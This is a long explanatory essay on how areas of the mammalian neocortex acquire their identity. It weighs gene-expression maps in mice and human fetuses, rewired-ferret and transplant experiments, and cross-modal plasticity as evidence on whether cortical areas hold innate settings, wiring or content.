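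FGF8 works through transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. According to *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action on Cortical COUP-TFI Translation*, FGF8 raises the level of one, Sp8, at the front of the cortex and lowers two others, Emx2 and COUP-TFI, which favour the development of rear areas. Mice whose cortex lacks COUP-TFI have a greatly enlarged M1, at the expense of S1. In *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling between related cortical primary and higher order sensory areas*, Zembrzycki, Stocker and colleagues (2015) made V1 larger or smaller by raising or lowering Emx2 in mice. The higher visual areas, which surround V1 and process its signals further, grew or shrank in proportion. O'Leary, the best-known advocate of the protocortex, co-wrote this paper, which is evidence that genes control the size of V1.

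### Cortex without its thalamic axons

The opposite experiment leaves the cortex's own genes alone and stops thalamic axons from arriving. Miyashita-Lin and colleagues (1999) used mice with a mutation in Gbx2, a gene the thalamus needs to develop, so thalamic axons did not reach the cortex. The genes they measured there still showed broad regional patterns of activity. Reviewers differ in how strongly they state this result. *The Developing, Aging Neocortex* (2012) calls the patterns "unperturbed", while Cadwell and colleagues write only that losing the axons does not entirely abolish them.

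The finding concerns gene expression at one age. It shows that the cortex can form broad regions without thalamic axons. But the mice die at birth, before barrels and most of the features that distinguish adult areas have appeared, so they can't show whether the cortex could go on to form a V1 with its proper layers and a sharp edge.

In *Geniculocortical input drives genetic distinctions between primary and higher-order visual areas*, Chou, Babot and colleagues (2013) genetically eliminated the axons that run from the lateral geniculate nucleus to the cortex. Without these axons, the normal differences in gene activity between V1 and the higher visual areas did not develop. The axons were therefore necessary for this part of V1's identity, although earlier studies had concluded that transcription factors in the dividing cells specify V1. Chou and colleagues proposed that area patterning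 happens in several stages.

Their result doesn't conflict with the Gbx2 result, because the two concern differences at different scales. Broad regions of the cortex differ in gene expression at birth even without thalamic axons, but V1 and the visual areas next to it develop their normal differences only if the visual axons arrive.

Cadwell and colleagues describe a similar result in the touch system from Pouchelon and colleagues (2014), who destroyed the thalamic nucleus that normally supplies layer 4 of S1. The layer 4 neurons in S1 then came to resemble those of S2, the neighboring secondary touch area, in both the genes they expressed and how they functioned. This experiment did show a change in function, though only in one class of neuron. The neurons also remained touch neurons, much as V1 without its axons lost what separates it from other visual areas but remained visual.

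Both experiments removed the axons entirely, eliminating their electrical activity and the molecules they release, so neither can show which of the two the cortical neurons needed.

### Thalamic size, thalamic waves and the size of areas

Other experiments left the axons in place but changed their number or what they carried. Cadwell and colleagues describe work by Vue and colleagues (2013), who altered a signalling pathway in mice to make the lateral geniculate nucleus larger or smaller than normal. The size of V1 changed in the same direction. V1's size thus depends on the nucleus as well as on Emx2 within the cortex, and the genome influences both.

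Before birth, waves of calcium pass through each sensory nucleus of the thalamus, spreading from cell to cell through small channels called gap junctions. Like the retinal waves, they arise without any signal from the outside world. Moreno-Juan and colleagues (2017) varied this thalamic activity, measured the size of cortical areas, and found that the areas reach the right size only if the waves occur normally.

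It is not settled how thalamic axons could change the size of a cortical area, but they may do so by changing how fast radial glia, the cells that produce cortical neurons, divide. They had this effect in laboratory cultures containing both thalamic and cortical tissue. The axons make a growth factor from the same family as FGF8. If they also change the rate of division in the embryo, the thalamus influences the cells that Rakic's protomap treats as the source of the map, and it becomes hard to separate causes in the dividing cells from causes in the incoming axons.

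Removing a fetal monkey's eyes, which deprives the visual cortex of its normal input, greatly reduces V1 if done before about embryonic day 80 and has a more modest effect if done later. Rakic proposed that the cortex that would otherwise have joined V1 becomes a hybrid, "area X", with some features of V1 and some of V2, the visual area next to it. That would imply that the tissue had already acquired some V1 character. Dehay and colleagues examined such cortex in 1996 and could not distinguish it from normal V2 by the arrangement of its cells. They had no other evidence to compare, however, and two patches with the same cell arrangement can still express different genes.

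### Ten million cells of mouse cortex

*Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) made that kind of comparison possible on a large scale. Tony Zador, whose 2019 paper on innateness Byrnes criticized, was a senior author. The team measured the activity of 104 genes, chosen because they distinguish types of neuron, directly in thin slices of mouse brain, so every cell kept its location. They mapped 10.3 million cells, about 4.2 million of them in the cortex, using one hemisphere from each of nine mice.

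The researchers sorted the excitatory neurons, which make up most of the cortex and increase activity in their targets, into nine broad types that nearly all areas share, and divided those into several dozen fine types. No fine type was exclusive to one area. In the first brain, a typical fine type appeared in between 6 and 12 of 37 areas. Areas differed in their proportions of the fine types, and these proportions often changed abruptly near borders that anatomists had already drawn. The researchers also cut the cortex into small blocks and had a program guess which area each came from. It was right for 69% of blocks using only the mix of fine types, 75% using the gene readings, and 8% using shuffled data.

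Areas with similar mixes formed groups. Visual and auditory areas were in one group, touch and movement areas were in another, and there were also groups of association, medial and lateral areas. These largely matched the groups that other researchers had found by tracing which areas send each other the most axons. Chen and colleagues call this "wire-by-similarity". The correlation links two of the meanings of identity, gene expression and connections, but doesn't show which produces the other.

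In the second part of the study, the researchers removed both eyes from four mice on the first day after birth. They examined the brains at 28 days, alongside those of four littermates that had undergone a sham operation. These eight brains supplied about 9.1 million of the cells. Blindness neither created nor eliminated any fine cell type, but it changed the proportions of the types, mostly in visual areas.

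To measure the effect of blindness, the researchers tried to tell from a block's mix of fine cell types whether it came from a blind or a sighted mouse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, V1 scored 0.90 and two neighbouring visual areas scored 0.70 and 0.66, while most areas were at chance. Sixteen fine types had become more or less common in V1. Those that increased most are usually common in the areas on either side of V1. Both the upper and deep layers changed.

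V1 had become more like its neighbours without turning into one of them. On a similar scale, V1 blocks from blind mice scored 0.98 for similarity to normal V1, compared with 0.97 for blocks from sighted littermates. Their similarity to one neighbouring visual area rose from 0.76 to 0.85, and to another from 0.83 to 0.89. The shift extended across all of V1 and wasn't concentrated at its edges, so moving borders can't account for it. This is closer to Rakic's hybrid than to a simple replacement of V1 by V2, although the comparison is loose because the monkeys lost their eyes before birth and Dehay's group counted a different feature.

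Chou and colleagues found that V1 lost the differences that separate it from higher visual areas when it developed without visual thalamic axons. Chen and colleagues found that V1 kept most of these differences when the eyes were missing but the axons were in place. From this contrast, they conclude that the physical connection defines V1 and that activity from the eyes sharpens the mix of neurons there and in neighbouring areas.

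That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in timing. Thalamic axons first arrive beneath the mouse cortex around embryonic day 14, so the blinded mice had already had several days of contact between axons and cortex, and any activity that came with it, before losing their eyes. Removing the eyes also stops more than vision. Mice open their eyes about two weeks after birth, and until then the retina sends spontaneous waves, so an operation on day 1 stops both the waves and the later vision. An earlier study that kept young mice in the dark, which removes only vision, found changes mainly in neurons of the upper layers, while blinding affected all layers. This suggests that the waves matter too, though the mice in the dark lost their input at a later age. Finally, a panel of 104 marker genes could miss small changes in each neuron's gene expression, and the team did not examine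 the blind mice's connections or what their V1 neurons responded to.

### The human fetal cortex and the edge of V1

Nobody can perform such experiments on people, but Xuyu Qian and colleagues, including Rakic, produced a map of comparable size in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*. It mostly covers weeks 15 to 34 of gestation, with some adult tissue for comparison. The team measured the activity of 300 genes (960 in some later samples) in more than 18 million cells from eight cortical areas of ten individuals.

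The six layers are present earlier than anatomists had thought. Using gene expression, the researchers found neuron types characteristic of all six layers already in place at week 22, although under an ordinary microscope the fetal cortex showed no adult-like layers until the 34-week samples. They could distinguish layers 4 to 6 at week 15 and layers 3 to 6 at week 20, which matches the order in which the layers fill.

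The team found gradual change in most areas. Of 49 fine types of excitatory neuron that had finished migrating, 22 became steadily more common towards the front or the back of the brain, with no clear edge. The exception was the border between V1 and V2, where the neuron types changed abruptly at weeks 20 and 21, even though the tissue on the two sides looked identical under the microscope. In four pairs of closely related types, one type occupied V1 and the other V2. The border ran straight through every layer of the cortex and through the subplate, a temporary layer beneath it. Most of the genes that differed changed within one or two millimetres of the border. One of them, NPY, was almost on or off, with strong activity in layers 3 and 4 of V1. At week 18 the difference was modest and there was no border.

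The cell types typical of V1 occurred nowhere else, whereas those typical of V2 also occurred in many other areas, some as far forward as the frontal lobe. In the mouse, by contrast, every fine type appears in several areas. NPY also marked the border between V1 and V2 in fetal macaques, but not in mice or ferrets, so V1 may acquire its identity partly by a mechanism specific to primates.

The border between V1 and V2 did not extend downwards, which matters for the protomap. The dividing cells and the neurons still migrating past them looked the same below both areas. Qian and colleagues infer that V1 neurons acquire this part of their identity after they reach the cortex, and that the related types on the two sides of the border share ancestors and then diverge. They think the gradual front-to-back differences probably do come from the dividing cells, but their data offer only limited support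 for this, because the types of dividing cell they identified showed no visible preference for any area. Cadwell and colleagues report more direct evidence from a smaller comparison between the frontal cortex and V1. A few transcription factors differed between the dividing cells of the two regions, and hundreds of genes differed between their mature neurons. This suggests that the dividing cells carry a faint map, which becomes stronger in their descendants.

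The cause of the V1 border is inferred from timing and from animal studies. Qian's team suspect axons from the lateral geniculate nucleus of the thalamus, which they say reach the human cortex by weeks 12 to 14. At week 20, layer 4 neurons in V1 had more active genes for building synapses than those in V2. Stained tissue also contained more synapses in V1 than in V2 at week 20, but not at week 18. This would be expected if thalamic axons were making contact there. But V1 neurons might also form synapses early because of their own genetic programme, and human tissue taken at a few fixed ages cannot distinguish the two explanations.

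### The serial-homology model

Cadwell and colleagues propose a model of *serial homology* to reconcile the protomap and protocortex hypotheses. In animal anatomy, the term describes repeated parts that develop as variations on a common plan, such as the vertebrae of a spine. Applied to the cortex, it means that an excitatory neuron in V1 and its counterpart in S1 descend from parallel lineages with similar histories. Genes active in those lineages, together with proteins that nearby cells release, make the early neurons of one proto-region slightly different from those of another. The neurons remain adjustable for a time after cell division ends, and during that time activity gives them their final character and turns gradual transitions between regions into borders.

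Cadwell and colleagues also offer a reason evolution might have arrived at this arrangement. In the worm *C. elegans*, each cell has the same ancestry in every individual. In a mammal's brain, stem cells instead adjust how often they divide in response to signals around them, which helps control the brain's size. The drawback is that a cell's ancestry no longer determines exactly what it must become. Leaving neurons adjustable until activity has acted on them would solve that problem.

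The mouse data fit this account well. Areas share the same fine cell types but in different proportions, as expected if they are variations on a common plan. Blinding made V1 more like other areas in its group and left the groups intact. Chen and colleagues propose that the groups form independently of signals from the sense organs, which would make them good candidates for proto-regions. But they tested this only by removing the eyes, and only after birth, by which time earlier signals may already have helped the groups form.

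The human data fit the first half of the model better than the second. Broad gradients along the length of the cortex are roughly what proto-regions should look like, and the V1 border appears only after neurons have migrated, as the model requires. But the border is already sharp at gestational week 20, about 18 weeks after conception. Cadwell and colleagues date the first spontaneous activity of human cortical neurons to about the same time, and the first thalamic synapses in layer 4 of the visual cortex to a week later. So the border was sharp when the activity that is supposed to sharpen it had barely begun. Perhaps thalamic axons act chemically before they form working synapses in layer 4, or perhaps they act through earlier contacts in the subplate, as Qian's team suggest. The dates may also be off by a week or two, since the studies used different fetuses and methods. The arrival of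 the first thalamic axons is in dispute too. Cadwell and colleagues cite evidence of thalamic fibres in the human cortical wall some six weeks after conception, before any cortical neurons form and far earlier than the dates that Qian's team use.

Something similar is true of the mouse if Chen and colleagues are right that the presence of thalamic axons defines V1 and activity only refines it. The model would then need a step between the genetic proto-regions and the refinement by activity, in which the mere presence of axons gives an area much of its character. That would be a modest change, and Cadwell and colleagues already list signalling molecules from thalamic axons among the influences on young neurons.

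Neuron types found only in V1 are harder to explain, because activity that adjusts the proportions of a shared set of types would not be expected to produce a type unique to one area. Qian and colleagues suggest a separate, highly localized programme for V1. V1 may be an exception, or it may be the first area that anyone has examined closely enough. The team could not locate the primary touch and auditory areas precisely in their samples, and those areas also receive dense input from the thalamus, so the team could have missed sharp borders like V1's there.

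## Whether one part of the cortex can do another part's work

Qian's team found neuron types in fetal human V1 that no other area in their samples contained, so V1 might be able to do things that no other area could learn. One way to test this is to send signals from the eyes to a different patch of cortex and examine what develops there. If the whole cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, the new patch should learn to process visual signals. Learning from scratch alone doesn't predict this, since each area could have its own learning rule. The experiment also bears on innate knowledge, because evolution had no reason to put detectors for visual edges into cortex that normally receives sound. If such detectors appear there, the animal probably didn't inherit them ready-made.

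### Ferrets with eyes connected to the auditory cortex

A ferret's brain is very immature at birth. The axons from its thalamus are still in the subplate and have not yet grown into the cortex proper, so a surgeon can change what they will carry. The method began with Schneider's work on newborn hamsters. According to the review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, he destroyed the upper layers of the superior colliculus, where many retinal axons normally end, and some retinal axons then grew into parts of the thalamus that normally receive little or no visual input. Frost, working with hamsters, and Mriganka Sur, working with ferrets, also cut the fibres that bring sound or touch to the thalamus. Retinal axons then made strong connections in the nucleus that had lost its usual input.

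Sur's group at MIT used the auditory version, in which visual signals travelled from the retina to the medial geniculate nucleus and on to A1, the primary auditory area. Sur points out in *Cortical Development* (2015) that the ferrets' axons between thalamus and cortex were the normal ones, and only the activity they carried was different. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of activity, which removing the axons could not do.

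In a normal ferret, A1 contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, because the cochlea, the sense organ for hearing, sorts sounds by frequency along its length. The retina is a two-dimensional sheet, and in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found an orderly map of visual space in the A1 of rewired ferrets. The thalamic axons could not have produced this map by themselves, since they spread widely through A1 and overlap. Sur infers that neurons in the cortex strengthened some of the available synapses and weakened others, according to which inputs were active together. Neighbouring points on the retina tend to be active together, so this process would leave each neuron responding to one small part of the visual field.

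Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested whether rewired A1 also develops neurons tuned to the angle of an edge, like those in V1. They operated on six ferrets one day after birth and studied them as adults. They showed the animals striped patterns at different angles, recorded from single neurons, and in four animals imaged the cortex from above. The 42 neurons they recorded in rewired A1 were as selective for angle as 48 neurons in normal V1. As in V1, neurons that responded best to the same angle lay together in patches, and in some places the patches for different angles met around a point, like the blades of a pinwheel. Imaging detected no response to light in the A1 of two normal ferrets.

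But the map was less orderly than V1's. It had about 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in V1, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. The long-range connections within the upper layers may be the cause. In V1, these link patches that respond to similar angles. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer, a substance that travels along axons, at single points in the cortex to see which neurons connected there. The connected neurons formed about 12 patches in both V1 and rewired A1, compared with about 4 in normal A1. The patches in rewired A1 were larger than those in V1 and smaller than those in normal A1. Visual activity had made the connections more like V1's without removing the auditory pattern.

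When other researchers artificially stimulated the optic nerves of ferrets, they found the opposite combination, with V1 neurons poorly tuned to angle but arranged in a normal map. Sharma and colleagues conclude that tuning and layout are independent, but they warn that the stimulation began late in development and may have been too crude to disrupt the map. If the comparison holds, incoming activity largely determines what single neurons detect, while an area's existing connections do more to determine how those neurons are arranged. Sur told MIT News, in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

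### What the rewired ferrets could see

A map in the cortex is of no use to the animal unless the rest of the brain can interpret it. Sarah Pallas's lab describes an old assumption that sensory areas are "labeled lines", so that any activity in the auditory cortex produces a sensation of sound. Pressing on a closed eyelid makes people see flashes for a similar reason. Laurie von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this assumption in 2000 on ferrets with one rewired hemisphere. They trained the animals to respond in one way to a light and in another way to a sound, then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets gave the response for light, though they should have given the response for sound if activity in A1 always counted as sound.

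The main worry with such a test is that a surviving normal visual pathway produced the behaviour. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes lesions that addressed this. When the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus, performance hardly changed. When they destroyed the rewired A1, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to the light but still responded to sounds. The auditory cortex was therefore necessary for the visual behaviour. Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish finer stripes from coarser ones, though they needed coarser stripes than an animal with normal vision.

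The Pallas Lab reports that later work also found that vision impaired the processing of sound in rewired auditory cortex that had kept some of its hearing. Results in hamsters broadly agree with those in ferrets. Sur says that the hamsters' A1 neurons were, if anything, more like V1 neurons than the ferrets' were, and some responded to both light and sound. When hamsters' retinal axons went to the touch thalamus instead, neurons in the touch cortex responded to light and were about as selective for angle and direction of movement as neurons in normal visual cortex.

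### Moving the tissue instead of the signals

Transplants test the same question by replacing a piece of cortex with tissue from another area while leaving the incoming signals unchanged. In 1991 Schlaggar and O'Leary moved embryonic visual cortex into the touch cortex of rats. Axons from the touch thalamus grew into the graft, and it formed barrels like those that normally map the whiskers. Visual cortex therefore has the cortical machinery that barrels require, although it never normally forms them. Barrels are an anatomical pattern, though, so their presence doesn't prove that the graft processed touch as well as the original tissue would have.

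Sur reviews several transplant experiments in which the age of the donor embryo largely determined whether the graft took on the character of its new site.

| Cortex moved | New site | Younger graft | Older graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic cortex (involved in emotion and memory) | Touch cortex | At day 12, can acquire the inputs and molecules of the new site | Has lost this ability |
| Visual cortex | Touch cortex | Before day 16, connects substantially with the touch thalamus | Connects with the visual thalamus |
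| Cortex from the back of the brain | Frontal cortex | At day 12, can send axons to the spinal cord, as frontal cortex does | At day 14, sends axons to the superior colliculus, as visual cortex does |
| Perirhinal cortex (next to the hippocampus) | Parietal cortex | At day 12, forms the new site's connections with other cortical areas | At day 14, forms the connections of its original site |

Cells commit to a layer in a similar way. McConnell and Kaznowski transplanted dividing cells from embryos that were making layer 6 neurons into older animals that were making neurons for layers 2 and 3. Cells taken before or during the copying of their DNA joined the host's upper layers. Cells taken later in the cell cycle went to layer 6, as they would have in the donor.

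The youngest grafts are evidence against a strict protomap, but not against a default map that signals from neighbouring tissue can override. The older grafts show that the tissue becomes committed early, over a few days. But every commitment in the table concerns where axons go or come from, which is architecture. A piece of cortex can be committed to connecting with the visual thalamus without containing any knowledge of what things look like.

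In the rewired ferrets, the auditory cortex still received its usual axons from the auditory thalamus, yet neurons there came to respond to edges. An area's large-scale wiring can therefore be fixed before its function is.

### Visual cortex in people who were born blind

Braille readers distinguish patterns of raised dots about 2.3 millimetres apart, and experienced blind readers average 7.5 characters a second. Brain scans of blind people show activity in the visual cortex while they read. This activity might be a by-product, so on its own it is weak evidence that the visual cortex helps. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) allows a more direct test, because a coil held against the head briefly disrupts the cortex beneath it. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, blind people made twice as many errors reading Braille when TMS was applied over the primary visual cortex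 (V1), at the back of the head, as when the pulses were directed into the air.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that V1 had become a touch area. TMS over the back of the head impaired Braille reading more than TMS over the part of the touch and movement cortex that serves the reading hand. They consider this a warning sign, because disrupting a substitute touch area should not do more damage than disrupting the original one. The objection is not decisive, since the visual cortex might have taken on a later stage of reading while touch processing stayed where it was. Consistent with that, TMS over V1 also impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have come from trouble with language. TMS also disrupts cortex beyond the spot under the coil, so neither experiment can show that the effect came from V1 specifically.

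Sound and touch have possible routes into the visual cortex. The review *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes fibres from the auditory and touch parts of the thalamus to the visual cortex in blind opossums, and direct connections from auditory areas to V1 in monkeys and other primates with normal sight. The connections in sighted primates affect how to interpret the human evidence, because blindness might only have strengthened an input that everyone has.

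### The argument that the capacity was there already

Makin and Krakauer extend this doubt to nearly all the famous cases of cortical takeover. They argue that an area has reorganized only if it has a new input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in normal animals, and affects behaviour as a result. Otherwise, they say, the brain has strengthened something existing. They call this *unmasking* when the connections existed but were too weak to have much effect.

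In one of their examples, researchers destroyed the barrel for one whisker in mice and looked for neurons in the neighbouring barrels that had switched to responding to that whisker. The number of neurons that responded to the whisker did not increase. Some neighbouring neurons had responded to it all along, and their responses grew stronger, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on it.

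They give a similar explanation for the recovery of language after early brain damage. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere. Children who lose left-hemisphere language areas to a stroke around birth sometimes develop normal language, and their brain scans show activity in the corresponding areas on the right. Those areas are also active during language tasks in people with undamaged brains, but less so. Many children with such strokes recover poorly, which is hard to explain if any healthy patch of cortex can take over any job.

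In blind people, most of the responses to touch and sound occur in higher visual areas, and Makin and Krakauer argue that many of these areas were never purely visual. When sighted people learned to read Braille by touch, they too activated an area normally associated with reading print. An area that responds when sighted people see body parts also responds when blind people feel models of hands. Such areas seem to process the same subject matter whether the input comes from sight or touch. Makin and Krakauer also cite children who had congenital cataracts removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately, and some visual illusions worked on them, which would be surprising if hearing or touch had taken over the visual cortex. However, cataracts may let some light through, so the children may have had some visual input before surgery.

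Experiments on deaf cats allow a better-controlled comparison. Some cats that are deaf from birth locate objects at the edge of their vision better than hearing cats do. This advantage disappeared when researchers temporarily cooled a higher auditory area that normally locates sounds. Cooling the same area in hearing cats did not affect their vision. In the deaf cats, the area helped to locate sights instead of sounds, which seems to be much the same computation on a different input. Cooling A1, the primary auditory area, did not affect the deaf cats' vision. Makin and Krakauer conclude that even after a lifetime of deafness, primary sensory areas are not "pluripotent", meaning capable of taking on any function.

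They accept more of the ferret evidence, including that A1 developed a map of angles after the surgery gave it a new input. But the behavioural test required only that the ferrets detect a light, which doesn't need neurons tuned to angle. They therefore think A1 has a general ability to detect signals in any input, and they ask whether rewiring would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, whose architecture is less like V1's. Their account of the behaviour leaves out the ferrets' ability to distinguish fine stripes from coarse ones, which requires more than detecting a light. That ability still doesn't require tuning to angle, so their central objection still holds in a weaker form. Sur had drawn a stronger conclusion from the same experiment, that an area's function depends fundamentally on the pattern of activity it receives as it develops.

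### Learned or unmasked

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing two questions, whether an area can learn the work and whether it takes over the work after an injury. The A1 of a rewired ferret helped with vision, and it received strong visual signals through its main input from the thalamus. The A1 of a deaf cat received no such signals and did not help with vision, most likely because it had little visual input to learn from. Makin and Krakauer make a good case that brains seldom reassign primary areas on their own. The ferrets are the more relevant test of the hypothesis that the cortex is a general learner, and their primary auditory area did acquire visual responses.

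A capacity that was "already there" is also not necessarily innate. The sighted people whose visual cortex responds to touch or sound were adults who had spent decades seeing, touching and hearing the same objects, so they could have learned those connections. This argument is harder to make for people who have never seen, and for the responses to faces in blind people discussed later. Still, an area might develop the same subject matter in blind and sighted people because it has the same large-scale connections in both.

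The ferret data contain some evidence that learning did more than unmask existing circuits. Long-range connections in rewired A1 had three times as many patches as in normal A1. They also spread from side to side, as in V1, whereas those in normal A1 run from front to back. Stronger signals through an unchanged circuit wouldn't produce these differences. The evidence is less clear for the tuning of single neurons. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex of normal ferrets respond to light, so rewired A1 may have begun with a few weak visual inputs. These scattered responses are far from an ordered map of angles, but they make it harder to claim that everything visual in A1 came from the surgery. Rewiring a ferret and depriving it of both retinal waves and light would separate the possibilities. If its A1 neurons were still tuned to angle,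 patterned activity from the eyes could not have produced that tuning.

It is equally hard to tell whether A1 learns to see as well as V1 would. The rewired ferrets had poorer vision and a less orderly map, which could be because A1 has settings that suit sound or because its input differed from V1's. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the retinal axons in the rewired pathway seem to come from W cells, whereas V1 gets its signals mainly from X and Y cells, which are different types of retinal neuron. The auditory thalamus also remained partly auditory. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* reports that retinal axons formed separate clusters for each eye there, as in the visual thalamus, but the nucleus kept its normal arrangement of cells. Poorer input could explain some or all of the poorer vision, so a fair comparison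 would have to give both areas the same signals.

Swapping signals or tissue between areas is also limited because it can reveal only what differs between them, however good the surgery. Suppose genes gave every sensory area the same rough starting connections, which happened to develop into edge detectors when given any two-dimensional input. Rewired A1 would then develop edge detectors, just as it would if it had learned them from scratch. The ferret experiments are good evidence that sensory areas share most of their machinery, and they make it unlikely that V1 alone inherits knowledge of edges. To test whether the shared machinery contains any knowledge, researchers have to examine what the cortex can do before it has had anything to learn from.

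## What the differences between areas encode: settings or knowledge

Cortical areas share most of their machinery, but some differences between them appear before birth. These differences may be only settings, or they may include knowledge, such as ready-made detectors for the things each area will deal with.

### Four combinations

Whether an area gets its identity from dividing cells or from incoming axons doesn't determine whether its connections contain anything useful before it learns.

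| | The area learns from scratch | The area holds innate content |
|---|---|---|
| Protomap: dividing cells carry a map of the areas | Genes give each patch its own cell counts and learning rate, but its connections start out uninformative | Genes lay out the areas and also wire particular circuits in each, such as edge detectors in V1 |
| Protocortex: incoming axons give areas their identity | A uniform sheet becomes visual or auditory by learning from the signals that reach it | Signals from the thalamus switch on a ready-made visual circuit in whichever patch they reach |

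Alex Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020), an essay on whether the cortex is one general-purpose machine, includes the idea of a ready-made circuit activated by a trigger. Zhu compares patches of cortex to stem cells, which start out alike and then specialize according to their surroundings. A patch might give one hard-coded response when it detects visual signals and another when it detects sound. Outside signals would then determine the patch's identity, as the protocortex hypothesis holds, but the genome would specify the resulting circuit.

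The developmental experiments support a mixture of the two rows, since broad regions form without thalamic axons but V1 needs them. The rewired ferrets are better evidence on the columns. They count against edge detectors that genes wire into V1 alone, but less against the trigger idea, because visual signals might have switched on a visual circuit in A1. Since A1 kept its ordinary auditory axons, the trigger would have to be the pattern of activity and not a chemical label on the axons. But rewired A1 ended up with long-range connections partway between those of normal A1 and V1, which doesn't look much like a switch. This makes a trigger less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a switch might produce something half-finished in unsuitable tissue.

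So the left column fits sensory cortex better. The gene surveys add little either way, because a marker gene identifies a neuron's type but not which neighbours it connects to or how strongly. Neuron types found only in human V1 could belong to a patch with unusual settings or to one with built-in circuits.

### What a measurement can reveal

A difference between areas counts as a setting if a few numbers describe it for the whole area. It counts as wiring if describing it requires a list of which layers, cell types or areas connect to which. It counts as content if describing it requires picking out particular neurons or connections and relating them to something in the world.

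The longest list of differences comes from critics of the idea that the cortex is uniform. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), the companion to an article in *Science*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and his co-authors Adam Marblestone and Tom Dean argue that the cortex contains many different kinds of circuit. For example, pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, have on average up to 23 times more dendritic spines than pyramidal cells in the primary visual areas. Spines are the small protrusions on which a neuron receives most of its excitatory signals. Neurons in the frontal cortex are also substantially more likely to connect back to one another, which modellers call *recurrence*. *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system* adds that the ratio of excitation to inhibition and the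 activity of related receptor genes rise from sensory to higher areas, and that all of these gradients suggest stronger recurrence.

Recurrence affects how long activity lingers. Neuroscientists measure this by the *intrinsic timescale*, which is how long a neuron's spontaneous activity keeps resembling its earlier activity. According to *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, a study of marmosets, the timescale is typically tens of milliseconds in primary sensory areas and often hundreds of milliseconds or longer in association areas, which combine information from several sources. Experiments have found the same ordering in mice, macaques and humans.

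A very simple model shows how little it takes to produce this range. Let a unit receive random input and also a fraction $w$ of its own previous activity:

$$r_{t+1} = w\,r_t + \text{input}_t.$$

The correlation between its activity now and $k$ steps later is $w^k$, which equals $e^{-k/\tau}$ with

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln w}.$$

If each step lasts 10 milliseconds, $w = 0.5$ gives a timescale of about 14 milliseconds, $w = 0.9$ gives 95 and $w = 0.99$ gives nearly a second. Changing one number in the same equation therefore covers the whole range from sensory to association cortex. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations*, a review, reports that a more realistic model, a network of connected regions, reproduced the differences in timescale once it included anatomical data on the connections between areas and the recurrence within them. So timescales seem to depend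 on both settings and wiring.

These differences in timescale may not be innate settings, however. In the model, $w$ is a connection strength, and learning can change connection strengths. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* finds that timescales shift with what an animal attends to, and *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* finds that in people they keep developing through childhood and adolescence. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* notes that they also vary among neurons of the same area. Adult measurements alone can't show how much of the difference was there at the start. Still, the differences don't look like content, since a patch that holds signals for a long time has to learn which signals to hold.

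Most of the other differences that Marcus and colleagues list are also settings or wiring. Areas differ in their proportions of the various classes of interneurons, the mostly inhibitory cells that connect locally. About 75% of interneurons in V1 contain the protein parvalbumin, whereas the largest class in the prefrontal cortex, at about 45%, contains a different protein, calretinin. Areas also differ in the wiring within a column. The strongest local connections in motor cortex run from layer 2 down to layer 5, while primary sensory areas have prominent connections running up from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 and from layer 5 to layer 2. The inference rule differs too, since most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken when a neuron fires in quick succession, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen. All of these differences are compatible with learning from scratch.

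Marcus and colleagues propose that molecular tags might guide the "last mile" of wiring differently in each area, even if the overall shape of neurons and the arrangement of layers are the same everywhere. For instance, layer 5 neurons with one tag might form strong synapses only with cells that carry a matching tag, while neurons with another tag might adjust their synapses by learning. Two areas could then look alike under a microscope but contain quite different circuits, and those differences could encode knowledge. A molecular code of this kind helps determine where some layer 5 neurons send their long axons, but Marcus and colleagues say it was unknown whether such a code also works in local circuits.

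So no measurement on their list is direct evidence of innate content, but hardly any of them could have been, because spine counts, cell proportions and connection probabilities are averages over many neurons. An edge detector wired by genes and a neuron with random weights would add the same number of spines to the average. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, in an animal that had not yet had any activity to learn from.

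### From three layers to six

Not all of the cortex has six layers. The hippocampus and the primary olfactory cortex have about three, and anatomists call this older kind *allocortex*. The layering changes gradually between the two kinds, so areas with very different layering are not neighbours. If the two kinds ran different algorithms, one might expect a clear break instead. *The Structural Model* (García-Cabezas, Zikopoulos and Barbas, 2019) describes the transition in rhesus monkeys through the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain. The part next to the olfactory cortex has no layer 4. Further out, a rudimentary layer 4 appears, and then a better-developed one. The secondary touch area has a denser layer 4, and part of S1 has one that is thicker and denser still.

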